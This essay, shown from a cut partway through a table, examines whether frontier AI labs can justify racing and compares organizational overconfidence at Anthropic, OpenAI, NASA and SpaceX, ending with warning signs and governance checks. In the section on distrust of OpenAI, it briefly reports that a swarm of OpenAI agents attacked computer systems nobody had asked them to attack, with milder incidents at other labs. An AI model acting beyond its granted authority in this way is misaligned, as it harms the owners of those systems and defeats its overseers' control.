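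| 40% | 10% | 17% | 14.2% | 41% |
| 40% | 16% | 17% | 16.6% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% | 17% | 16.3% | 23% |

Influence over rivals can matter more than the company's own safety record, and it can also make leading less important. If rivals still copy it, a company with only a 10% chance of leading has almost as much room as the one in the first row. A company that is not trying to win also probably makes others hurry less. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top works to some extent even for a company that is behind, though less powerfully.

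The numbers apply to the decision to join the frontier. A company already there has done most of the damage it will do by speeding up AI development, and leaving would not undo it. Anthropic's managers could be right to keep the company going now even if its founders were wrong to start it in 2021. They can still decide how aggressively to advance AI.

### Several labs cannot each be the safest

People who thought the existing AI labs could not be trusted have repeatedly started new ones. Musk and Altman started OpenAI because they distrusted Google. Researchers who disagreed with OpenAI's direction on safety left to found Anthropic. Musk started xAI in 2023, and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

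If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each believe that a victory by either of the others would be more dangerous than their own, at least two of them are wrong, though all three could be safer than a reckless fourth lab. Outsiders cannot easily tell which labs are wrong, and insiders' confidence doesn't help because people at all three labs are confident.

Companies can also raise the overall risk when each one's calculation looks sound on its own. Suppose three careful companies each expect a 40% chance of leading. Those chances total 120%, so at least one company is overestimating its own, as Camerer and Lovallo's quiz players did when they forgot how many other good players had signed up. Suppose the three really have a combined chance of 60%. Their entry would cut the risk from 20% to 14% if it made no one hurry. But if each entry raises everyone's risk by 20%, which is below the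 25% limit, the three together multiply the risk by 1.2³, or about 1.73. That brings it to about 24%, which is higher than if all three had stayed out.

Independent judgment makes this worse because the most optimistic group can decide the outcome for everyone. If five groups each have a one in five chance of wrongly concluding that their entry would help, the chance that at least one enters is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse.

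OpenAI has more recently used an argument that avoids some of this difficulty. In *People must remain in control of the future*, dated November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Several labs can believe that without contradicting one another, and none has to be the safest. But the argument gives no lab a reason to be ahead. It also implies that more competitors are a benefit, whereas in the racing model of Armstrong and his coauthors, more teams usually meant more danger.

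### A letter from a former Anthropic researcher

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led a team that built tools for its researchers. He left in the late summer of 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026; revised December 1), he writes that he believes the founders are sincere and that Amodei cares about the world. His complaint is that people who sincerely think Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good have "a strong altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead", which makes compromises on safety easier to justify.

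He describes a gradual change in Anthropic's position. At first the company was unsure whether it should make models more capable at all. Then it planned to stay near the frontier without speeding up its advance. Eventually, he says, staff came to think it desirable to push toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI. Each position may have seemed a small step from the last, as each new case of foam damage did at NASA.

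Zarkesh credits Anthropic with useful alignment research, work on regulation and sacrifices, but he doubts that these outweigh the harm. He thinks the company sped up the AI race by advancing the frontier and pressuring OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's models also helped Chinese developers, who could train their own models on Claude's answers (distillation).

Anthropic justifies its speed by its distrust of other labs, so a kinder view of them would weaken the justification. In the letter, Zarkesh says he thinks this gives the company a reason to stay pessimistic about its rivals, OpenAI in particular. He found the same reason in himself, because people who have built their identity on altruism find it very uncomfortable to think that their work may do harm. He did not see how much this had biased him until he left, and he came to regard his earlier attitude to Altman as "far too cynical",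 according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026).

If Zarkesh is right, any safety measure a rival takes will look insincere to Anthropic. He cites OpenAI's decision in November to publish closely guarded figures on how its models improve, which he calls "a true olive branch", and objects that Amodei referred to it dismissively. EconoTimes reports his view that a company that has alienated its rivals will find it hard to set them an example. Faisal (2026) reports in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* that he proposes that Amodei and Altman talk to each other directly. Anthropic declined to comment on the letter.

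Zarkesh knew the company from the inside, and he wrote before anyone could know how the race would turn out, so hindsight is not a problem. But he does not try to measure how much Anthropic sped up the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than three months before Claude was on sale, so Anthropic did not start the commercial race. He also changed his mind partly through conversations with employees of other labs, who have reasons to want a kinder view of their employers.

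Distrust of OpenAI may be justified too. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked there for years, and Amodei passed up at least one chance to blame the company. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it would be a mistake to treat this as one company's failure, because similar though less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. This suggests that he does not need OpenAI to look uniquely dangerous, though he may judge its safety measures more harshly than its accidents.

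### Other critics and other staff

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for years that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI safely. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he discusses what he calls the labs' excuse, that they cannot stop the development of superintelligence but can pursue it more safely than their competitors. He admits he is not confident about whether this makes the work moral, but he argues that anyone who sets out to build superintelligence also takes on a greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary.

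Anyone who argues that the AI race is inevitable can fairly be judged by whether they are working hard to end it, as people who sincerely regret a race should be. Soares thinks Anthropic fails this test. He complains, for instance, that when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei instead discussed what a departing employee had meant. Eleven days after Soares published his criticism on November 19, Amodei proposed federal legislation to limit the speed of AI development. The proposal is an attempt to change the circumstances behind the race, though Soares wants much more.

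Jacob Coxon, the departing employee, had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. On September 8 he announced his resignation from Anthropic, and according to Fortune (2026), he said both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. According to Soares, Amodei told Cooper that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic, and Coxon disavowed this almost at once.

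A colleague, speaking only for himself, gave a similar account. According to another Fortune report (2026), he wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If he is right, the people who know most about the danger continue anyway, perhaps because they believe the argument for leading or because they have the most to lose by leaving.

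Some resignations from AI labs are not evidence about the race between them. The safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that a series of crises had put the world in peril, but he was proud of his work there, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'*. VKTR reported that another Anthropic safety researcher, Dylan Scandinaro, left the same month to become OpenAI's Head of Preparedness, which suggests that Anthropic is not the only lab where careful people work.

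A handful of resignations cannot show how common such doubts are, because people who resign in public are unusual and, as Zarkesh notes, few people leave Anthropic. Those who stay are also a biased sample, because many own shares in a company that has just gone public. Coxon had worked at both companies, so his charge that both put winning first is still relevant to their relative safety. If he is right, one may be only a little safer than the other, which would make the break-even figure small.

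### What Amodei answers, and whether rivals follow

In October Amodei replied at length to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, who had listed nine reasons to doubt Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Calvin's list included $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy use of AI to speed up AI research, a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law, and a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place".

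Amodei called the computing deals and the research ordinary business for a company with Anthropic's strategy. He accepted that the company could have handled the bill and the remark better. He also gave his own list of choices that had cost Anthropic money. The company had supported SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version. It had put strict filters on biological questions, delayed its Mythos model and refused to sell to Chinese-owned companies.

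Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive but thinks circumstances forced some of them. The choices are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say, but weaker evidence that the strategy works, because a company can make real sacrifices and still do more harm by speeding up the race than those sacrifices offset. Thompson (2026) is more critical in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, arguing that Anthropic's sincere belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively.

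The premise that a frontier lab can influence its competitors is easier to check. After Amodei promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, Altman wrote that it was "a great idea, and we will do the same" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). OpenAI announced agreements with its own outside assessors two months later. In an earlier example, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out which safeguards it would need as its models grew more capable. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a mostly critical essay, accepts that some of Anthropic's competitors probably have better safety practices than they would have had without Anthropic.

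But a nonprofit evaluator, now called METR, had developed the idea of such policies and helped Anthropic with its own. The British government had also asked the leading companies to publish their safety plans before its November 2023 summit. METR had a good deal of influence without selling AI models, and the government had some too. This counts against the view that only a leader can change what others do, although METR might have had less success without a prominent company to go first.

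Amodei's theory is that responsible practices spread through hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have said so. Nobody outside Anthropic has measured this effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also objects that a company competing to be the best at both safety and AI pushes its rivals to compete on both.

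Good examples have also come from outside Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reported in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry slowdown on September 6. That was days before Amodei's first essay.

### A pledge that changed and a run that waited

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped this unilateral promise. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping while competitors raced ahead. Amodei later defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

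The argument for staying at the frontier is more than an excuse. In the invented example, if a lab that pauses drops out of contention and a rival takes the lead, the risk rises from 16% back to 20%. But the same reasoning would justify breaking Anthropic's pledge to pause in any situation the pledge was written for. Competitors were always likely to be close behind when the models became dangerous, and the pledge was valuable because it would hold then. By early 2026, Anthropic's belief that it had to stay in the race had led it to release itself from its own rule.

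Zarkesh gives a smaller example. Anthropic decided to stop offering business customers zero data retention, under which it keeps no record of what they ask its models, then reversed the decision. Misuse is harder to investigate without records, but customers have legitimate reasons for wanting privacy, so this case is less clear than the pledge to pause.

Nine months after it dropped the pledge, Anthropic nevertheless delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on November 30 and said no particular incident had prompted it. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new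 frontier model to help build others. OpenAI had paused some of its training in August and again in September.

This is the best evidence against the charge that Anthropic will never risk falling behind. CA23 estimates that the company is unlikely to build a lead of even a month. If that is right, six weeks is a substantial sacrifice. Anthropic also chose this sacrifice itself and can end it at any time. Amodei writes that "if we ever came to believe differently" about whether safe AI is possible, "we would stop", but he does not say what evidence would change his mind.

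### Proposals to slow down together

A company has much less reason to fear falling behind if its rivals slow down too. In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing the whole industry. AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the attacks by OpenAI's agents had shown what a more capable swarm might do. He proposed embedded evaluators at every frontier company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Altman replied that he agreed about pacing. He said the shift toward safety would involve a tradeoff worth making, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

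By November the two companies had become more specific. Amodei asked for a law with risk assessments, outside audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on self-improving AI, as well as general pacing. Altman and Brockman asked for limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could loosen as safety methods improve. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control.

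Any shared limit needs something to measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes the error that a model makes in its basic training, when it learns to predict the next piece of text, called a token. If the model gave the *i*-th of *N* tokens the probability *pᵢ*, its log-perplexity is

−(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N).

Pachocki expects new and possibly transformative abilities when models reach 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test, where lower scores are better. At 0.70, a model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens (*e*⁰·⁷⁰ ≈ 2.01). Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that none will cross until they can monitor AI behavior well enough.

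OpenAI's figures on pretraining loss were published even though they would help competitors. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyzes the data, which cover 13 models tested on OpenAI's code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken about 11 months at the old pace but takes about seven weeks at the new one. Companies that start negotiating a limit when their models reach 0.70 would therefore probably pass 0.68 before they agreed.

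Error per token is hard to compare across labs. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total error of 175, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 300. Their scores are 0.70 and 0.58, so the second looks far more advanced and would reach any limit sooner. Dividing the error by the number of characters would fix this, but the labs would also have to test on the same text, and it would have to be text that none of them had used in training.

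Zarkesh admires OpenAI's disclosure but adds that training error is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do, because later training and safeguards also matter. He also suspects that OpenAI may favor a measure that suits its competitive position, though every lab probably does the same. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* describes Altman explaining to his staff three proposals that the industry had discussed, and says agreement is likely to be difficult. The disclosed data are useful in the meantime. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a critic of both OpenAI and Anthropic, who thanked OpenAI and noted that it had shared more than Anthropic.

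Some people think the proposals are far too modest. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause and a serious attempt at an international deal. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The case for leading is then about competition between countries rather than between Anthropic and OpenAI, and the evidence about a rival's intentions is even weaker.

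### Why an agreement could be illegal

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. A company may decide on its own to slow down, but a joint promise to delay better products resembles the agreements to limit output that courts treat most severely. A good motive is not a reliable defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Court held that the society could not defend its rule by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Industries do lawfully set safety standards together, and a limit based on monitoring might count as one, but a limit on how capable a model may become would be harder to describe as a safety standard.

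Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The law therefore makes it harder for the labs to do together what critics such as Soares ask. A lab that would rather not slow down can also cite the law as a respectable reason why it can't.

Antitrust law does not stop a company from delaying its own training run. Anthropic's old promise to pause would not violate it, because Anthropic made that promise alone. If Congress set the pace by law, as Amodei proposes, companies would be obeying that law and would not need an agreement with one another.

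## Which warning signs separate failures from successes

Most of the organizations described so far got into serious trouble, but the traits they share may be just as common among organizations that did well. People at NASA in the 1960s and at SpaceX thought their work was historic and that they were unusually good at it, and both organizations succeeded at things many experts had doubted.

### The moon landings

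In January 1967, a fire killed three astronauts in NASA's Apollo moon program during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin was full of pure oxygen, in which almost anything burns, and the crew could not open the hatch in time because it swung inward. Managers had not classed the test as hazardous because the rocket was unfueled. NASA flew no astronauts for more than 20 months while it redesigned the hatch and removed flammable materials. The fire also led Congress to create the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems* (2026).

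NASA then took another large risk with the Saturn V moon rocket. On its second uncrewed flight, in April 1968, two engines stopped early and another would not restart. The next Saturn V carried three men into orbit around the moon that December, partly because American officials feared that Soviet cosmonauts would get there first. Historians would probably call the decision hubris if the crew had died, but engineers had first found out what had gone wrong. They tested an engine's fuel line in a vacuum and saw a flexible section vibrate until it broke. In ordinary tests, frost had formed on the line and damped the vibration. They replaced the part before anyone flew, whereas NASA kept flying the shuttle for years without understanding why its O-rings eroded or its tank shed foam.

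### SpaceX and its most demanding customer

Elon Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 to settle people on Mars. *How SpaceX became NASA's go-to ride into orbit* (Bennett, 2020) recounts that the company's first three rockets failed and that it was close to bankruptcy when the fourth reached orbit in September 2008. A fourth failure might have made SpaceX another example of a founder who overrated himself. None of these rockets carried people, so the company could learn from its failures without killing anyone, whereas OceanGate took customers down in a hull it did not fully understand.

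NASA paid SpaceX $396 million to help it develop a larger rocket, the Falcon 9, and a cargo capsule, and in 2014 gave it a $2.6 billion contract to carry astronauts. Some people at NASA found the company's style frightening. Before the first Falcon 9 flight, in 2010, SpaceX staff used a blow dryer on electronics soaked by a storm. Before the second, Musk had an engineer cut six inches off a cracked engine nozzle with metal shears.

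In June 2015 a Falcon 9 carrying cargo to the International Space Station broke apart. SpaceX's investigators concluded that a steel part holding a helium bottle had most probably snapped because of a material defect. NASA's *SpaceX CRS-7 Accident Investigation Report* (2018) considers faulty installation and damage during manufacture just as credible, and blames SpaceX for a design error. SpaceX had used an industrial-grade part without adequate testing and ignored the maker's advice to choose one that could bear four times the expected load.

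SpaceX put more of the blame on its supplier, as Brown's theory of attributional egotism would predict. But Musk also told reporters that a run of successes had made the company complacent, according to Digital Trends. SpaceX and NASA corrected or reduced every credible cause before that version of the rocket flew again in January 2016.

NASA watched SpaceX's crewed program closely. In 2018, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel wrote that SpaceX gave NASA engineers "almost complete access" to its hardware-tracking system, Quartz reported. In 2020, a NASA manager told reporters that the agency had overseen SpaceX's software more closely than Boeing's because SpaceX's development method was unfamiliar, according to BNN Bloomberg.

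NASA hired both Boeing and SpaceX to fly astronauts, and Boeing's contract was worth $4.2 billion. Boeing's Starliner capsule had serious software faults on an uncrewed flight in December 2019. After thrusters failed on the first crewed flight, in June 2024, NASA brought the capsule home without its crew. NASA's inspector general concluded in *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* that the agency had at first been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience. NASA had not used its contractual right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator. By then SpaceX had completed 12 crewed missions.

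This comparison is fairer than most because the two companies did the same job for the same customer at the same time. Anyone who judged them by their manners in 2014 would have worried about SpaceX, which turned out to do better. But a comparison of two companies is weak evidence, and SpaceX may have done better partly because NASA distrusted it more. SpaceX has also flown too few crews to rule out a risk as high as the shuttle's.

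### Who gets hurt at SpaceX

SpaceX's safety record looks much worse on the ground. In 2023 the Reuters reporter Marisa Taylor documented at least 600 injuries to its workers since 2014, including eight accidents that led to amputations, and one death. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of Reuters* (2024) includes her article among the winning work. In 2022 the injury rate at SpaceX's site near Brownsville, Texas, was 4.8 per 100 workers, six times the space industry's average of 0.8. For years, most SpaceX sites had failed to send regulators the annual figures the law requires.

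Tom Moline, a former SpaceX engineer, told Taylor that staff saw themselves as hurrying to Mars to save humanity. He said the company "justifies casting aside anything that could stand in the way", including worker safety. SpaceX had fired him and several colleagues after they raised workplace complaints, so he may be bitter, but more than a dozen current and former employees also partly blamed the mission. The mission can't be the whole explanation, because the site in Redmond, Washington, shared it and had an injury rate equal to the industry average. The Brownsville site built rockets in tents, and many of its managers were in their twenties.

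The problem has continued. In 2025, the injury rate at SpaceX's Brownsville site, now called Starbase, was more than five times the national average for comparable factories, according to the Texas Observer's *Worker's Death at SpaceX Factory Followed Hundreds of Injuries in Recent Years*. In May 2026, a contractor's employee fell about 50 feet to his death there. SpaceX is contesting all eight citations it received after a crane tipped over. It also went through a two-day hearing in Washington state over a $6,000 fine for exposing workers to chemicals, after staff had filed dozens of internal complaints, according to Ford (2026), *SpaceX fights $6,000 WA fine for toxic exposure*.

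Testing without a crew can still endanger other people. Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, exploded twice over busy airspace in early 2025. *We're Too Close to the Debris* (Vogell, Philip and Waldron, 2026) reports that one airliner with 283 passengers was so low on fuel that its pilot flew through a designated debris zone to reach an airport. After a Starship flight in May 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required an investigation but had SpaceX lead it (Spaceflight Now, *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches*, 2026). *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship* (Vogell and Philip, 2026) describes an earlier accident report that the FAA released only with heavy redactions.

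SpaceX therefore accepted close inspection from a customer that could refuse to fly, but was more resistant to regulators whose fines were tiny. A single verdict on the whole company would hide this difference. It makes more sense to check each activity separately for warning signs, and to check again when it changes.

SpaceX is building a lander to put astronauts on the moon, which NASA wants to do before January 2029 and before China does. NASA requires one uncrewed landing and an engine restart, but does not require SpaceX to show that the lander can return to lunar orbit. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel said in October that it would ask NASA to re-examine the plan (Smith, 2026, *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO*). SpaceX and NASA also disagree about the requirements for manual crew control of the lander (Turner, 2026, *No Manual Control, No Rescue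 Plan, No Margin*).

### Signs that appear on both sides

Grand language about the mission is a poor warning sign because it was as common at Apollo-era NASA and SpaceX as at OceanGate. Long hours are also a poor sign, since many Apollo engineers and some Starbase employees worked more than 80 hours a week. Promises to put safety first don't separate failures from successes either. The Apollo 1 fire and both shuttle accidents happened at NASA while safety was officially a priority there, according to The Space Review.

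Duchon and Burns offer a longer, illustrative list of symptoms of an organization that loves itself too much, including eye-catching headquarters, fashionable clothes, stories of great triumphs and decisions that "bet the company". Showy offices are no better a sign than Enron's stadium deal, and SpaceX bet the company in 2008 and survived. Two other symptoms on the list, ignoring contrary evidence and shouting down contrary opinions, look more promising because they concern how people respond to bad news.

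### Signs that look more useful

Rejecting outside reviews is one of the better warning signs, though what an organization changes after a review is more informative than how it responds. SpaceX disputed NASA's diagnosis in 2015 but fixed the faults, while NASA did not carry out its own reviewers' main recommendation between the two shuttle accidents.

Another warning sign is that people who raise safety concerns have to prove the danger. Managers put that burden on worried engineers before Challenger's last launch and during Columbia's last flight. By contrast, after a Falcon 9 exploded during fueling in 2016, SpaceX had to persuade NASA that it could safely fuel a rocket with astronauts aboard. No organization can demand complete proof of safety and still fly, but managers should require at least as much evidence for claims that a flight is safe as for warnings that it isn't.

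Organizations also get into trouble by rewriting limits that begin to constrain them, as NASA did when it reclassified foam loss. The wording used to describe a problem is a poor guide to whether this is happening. In October 2024 a member of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel said that a slow-opening parachute on SpaceX's crew capsule was "within the family of expected performance", according to SpaceNews. NASA had used almost the same phrase about foam. But the capsule can land safely on three of its four main parachutes, whereas the shuttle's requirements did not allow foam loss at all. Engineers often have good reason to revise a limit after new tests. Revisions are more suspicious if they only ever loosen limits, and always just before the limits would have stopped something.

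Punishing dissent does not by itself separate failures from successes, since OceanGate and SpaceX both fired critics. It is probably most worrying when the critic was responsible for the safety of the thing they criticized, as OceanGate's director of marine operations was. Freedom to object is not enough, though. In 2024 the safety panel praised NASA because so many people had spoken up about whether Starliner should bring its crew home. A later investigation, which covered the program from its start and not just that decision, found that NASA's wish to keep two suppliers had affected how it judged the capsule's risks, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*.

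The last candidate, a habit of treating everything good that a rival does as a tactic, has the least evidence. Zarkesh's letter about Anthropic is the most direct account of it. A related case is the American bicycle maker Schwinn, whose executives belittled a pioneer of the mountain bike as an amateur and told him, "We know better than anybody." strategy+business' *The Line between Confidence and Hubris* (2017) retells the story as an example of dismissiveness. Schwinn went bankrupt in 1992. But the pioneer's account comes from a book published four years after the bankruptcy, and it shows contempt for a rival's skill rather than distrust of its motives.

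All five signs come from cases whose outcomes were already known or from one critic's account of a single lab, so they still need a fair test on other organizations.

### Scales and surveys

In 2015 Mary Beth Rousseau and Dennis Duchon published a scale for measuring organizational narcissism. They used factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike, and identified four parts: entitlement and superiority, denial and rationalization, self-aggrandizement, and exhibitionism. They then compared organizational narcissism with financial performance, efficiency, satisfaction and commitment.

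A preliminary finding was that narcissism can be good for a firm. That does not make it safe, because a firm can be profitable and its staff committed until shortly before a disaster, as happened at Enron. Success may also make people boast, so good performance could be causing high scores on the narcissism scale. Nobody has shown that a high score predicts serious failure.

Safety-culture surveys are more common. After Columbia, NASA surveyed employees at all 11 of its locations, and 45.2% responded, according to ISHN. The questions included whether procedures were fair, how well employees got on with their supervisors and whether they found management credible. If the employees who trusted management least were also the least willing to respond, the results would look too good. The consultants' 2004 report, *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA*, includes tests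 for this kind of bias.

Testing whether such surveys predict disasters is harder. If one organization in 100 has a disaster each year, researchers would have to follow 100 organizations for 20 years to observe about 20. Most studies therefore use ordinary injuries instead. In 2010 Jeremy Beus and colleagues combined the existing research and found that injuries predicted an organization's later safety climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. People may rate safety lower after a colleague gets hurt. Ordinary injuries are also a poor predictor of disasters. When the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, it had gone seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work.

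Interviews may reveal more than a questionnaire. In 2018 NASA ordered a safety review of SpaceX and Boeing that was to last months and involve hundreds of interviews, according to *NASA To Conduct Safety Review at SpaceX and Boeing*. *SpaceX, Boeing Safety Review Prompted by Past Tragedies, Not Just Musk* reports that NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, said he wanted to deal with any problems in workplace culture before astronauts flew. Interviewing employees before the flights avoids hindsight, though charming employees can still mislead interviewers.

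### How much one sign should change an opinion

Even a good warning sign says less than people tend to think, because many sound organizations show it too. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 ambitious firms will fail badly, and that a sign appears in 80% of the failures and 40% of the rest. Then 80 failing firms and 360 others show it. The chance that a firm with the sign will fail is

80 / (80 + 360) = 18%.

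That is almost twice the original 10%, but more than four in five firms with the sign will not fail badly.

Suppose a second sign has the same frequencies as the first and is independent of it, both among failures and among the other firms. Both signs then appear in 64 of the 100 failures and 144 of the other 900 firms, so the chance that a firm with both will fail rises to 64/208, or 31%. A firm without the first sign has a 20/560 chance of failing, or about 4%.

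Warning signs are seldom independent. A chief executive who hates bad news, for example, may both reject reviews and punish dissent. Suppose 80 firms that will fail and 360 that won't have the first sign, and that 90% of those failures and 80% of the other firms also have the second. Then 72 failures and 288 other firms have both, so a firm with both signs has only a 20% chance of failing. Five signs on a checklist can therefore seem like stronger evidence than they are if they all come from one person's temper.

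Hindsight has a similar effect. If the sign was really present in 50% of failures, but investigators report it in 80% because they know the outcome, then seeing it in a new firm raises the chance of a bad failure from 10% to only 12%. The starting chance matters too. If only 1% of firms fail badly, a sign that really appears in 80% of failures raises the chance to 2%. Nobody knows the right starting chance for frontier AI labs. Even a small chance can justify a closer look when a failure might harm many people.

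### What the signs would look like in an AI lab

The table describes evidence to look for, with an innocent explanation to rule out in each case.

| Sign | What would show it in an AI lab | Can outsiders see it? | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects outside reviews | Managers turn down every proposed evaluator or leave serious findings unanswered | Partly, if evaluators may publish | The evaluators lack expertise or might leak secrets |
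| Demands proof of danger | Staff must prove that a model is harmful to delay its release, while weak evidence of safety is enough to approve it | Rarely | Earlier tests already dealt with the concern |
| Rewrites limits when they bind | The lab raises a risk threshold, or makes the test easier, just as a model reaches it | Yes, if the lab publishes dated versions | New evidence showed that the old limit was wrong |
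| Punishes dissent | People who raise safety concerns lose their jobs, projects or access to information | Partly, through lawsuits and public resignations | The person leaked secrets or did poor work |
| Treats rivals' good conduct as tactics | Staff dismiss a rival's safety measure without examining it and cannot say what would impress them | Only in public remarks | The measure really is for show |

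Labs have already changed published pledges and lost staff who objected to their direction, so outsiders have some evidence to examine. But a lab can manage what outsiders see, for example by keeping a published threshold while quietly changing the test behind it, or by praising a rival in public while disparaging it in meetings. How much proof managers demand from a worried engineer is harder to fake, but usually only people inside the lab can observe it.

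## Which governance checks work on an organization that trusts itself

Most of the evidence about whether an AI lab deserves its own confidence is inside the lab, so outsiders have to rely on somebody who can get in. What that person can achieve depends on the answers to five questions:

- Who appoints them?
- What can they see?
- What can they publish?
- What can they stop?
- Who pays them?

A single weakness can make a governance check ineffective, even if the check is strong in other ways. OceanGate's director of marine operations knew the *Titan* well and wrote down what was wrong with it, but the company paid him and could fire him. The consultant Walgreens hired to assess Theranos did not depend on Theranos for his pay, but he never got to see its laboratory.

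### A separate key at NASA

In 2002 a task force advising NASA proposed that an independent safety office hold one of three "keys" needed to certify a space shuttle for flight. NASA and its main contractor would hold the other two. After the loss of Columbia, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered this proposal imperfect and recommended an independent technical authority. The authority would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide every request to waive them, and its staff would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A manager who wanted to keep flying despite foam loss would have needed the authority's permission.

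An extra key helps more the more independent its holder is. Suppose each of three people would recognize 70% of dangerous launches. If they judge independently, all three miss only 0.3³, or about 3%. If they all rely on the same faulty analysis, they miss 30%, the same as one person. Extra keys also block more safe launches. If three independent holders each wrongly refuse 5% of safe launches, at least one of them will block 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Managers notice those delays but can't see which refusals prevented an accident.

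The Board took its evidence from three organizations with good records. The Navy's nuclear propulsion program had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. If each reactor's risk of an accident had been above about 1 in 1,800 a year, the chance of such a record would have been less than 5%. The program's director serves for at least eight years, and its leaders expect managers to seek out objections when nobody raises any. Since 1996 the program had taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 of its people, while NASA had made little use of its own accidents in training. In the Navy's separate program to prevent flooding in submarines, a manager cannot relax a requirement without approval from both the technical authority and the people who verify compliance.

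The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit, checks rockets for the Air Force and sends it a formal letter when a rocket is ready to launch. The Board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches with this review and 14.6% for commercial launches, but the two groups may have flown different rockets. The Board also chose all three organizations because they were safe, so it could not tell how many unsafe organizations had similar arrangements.

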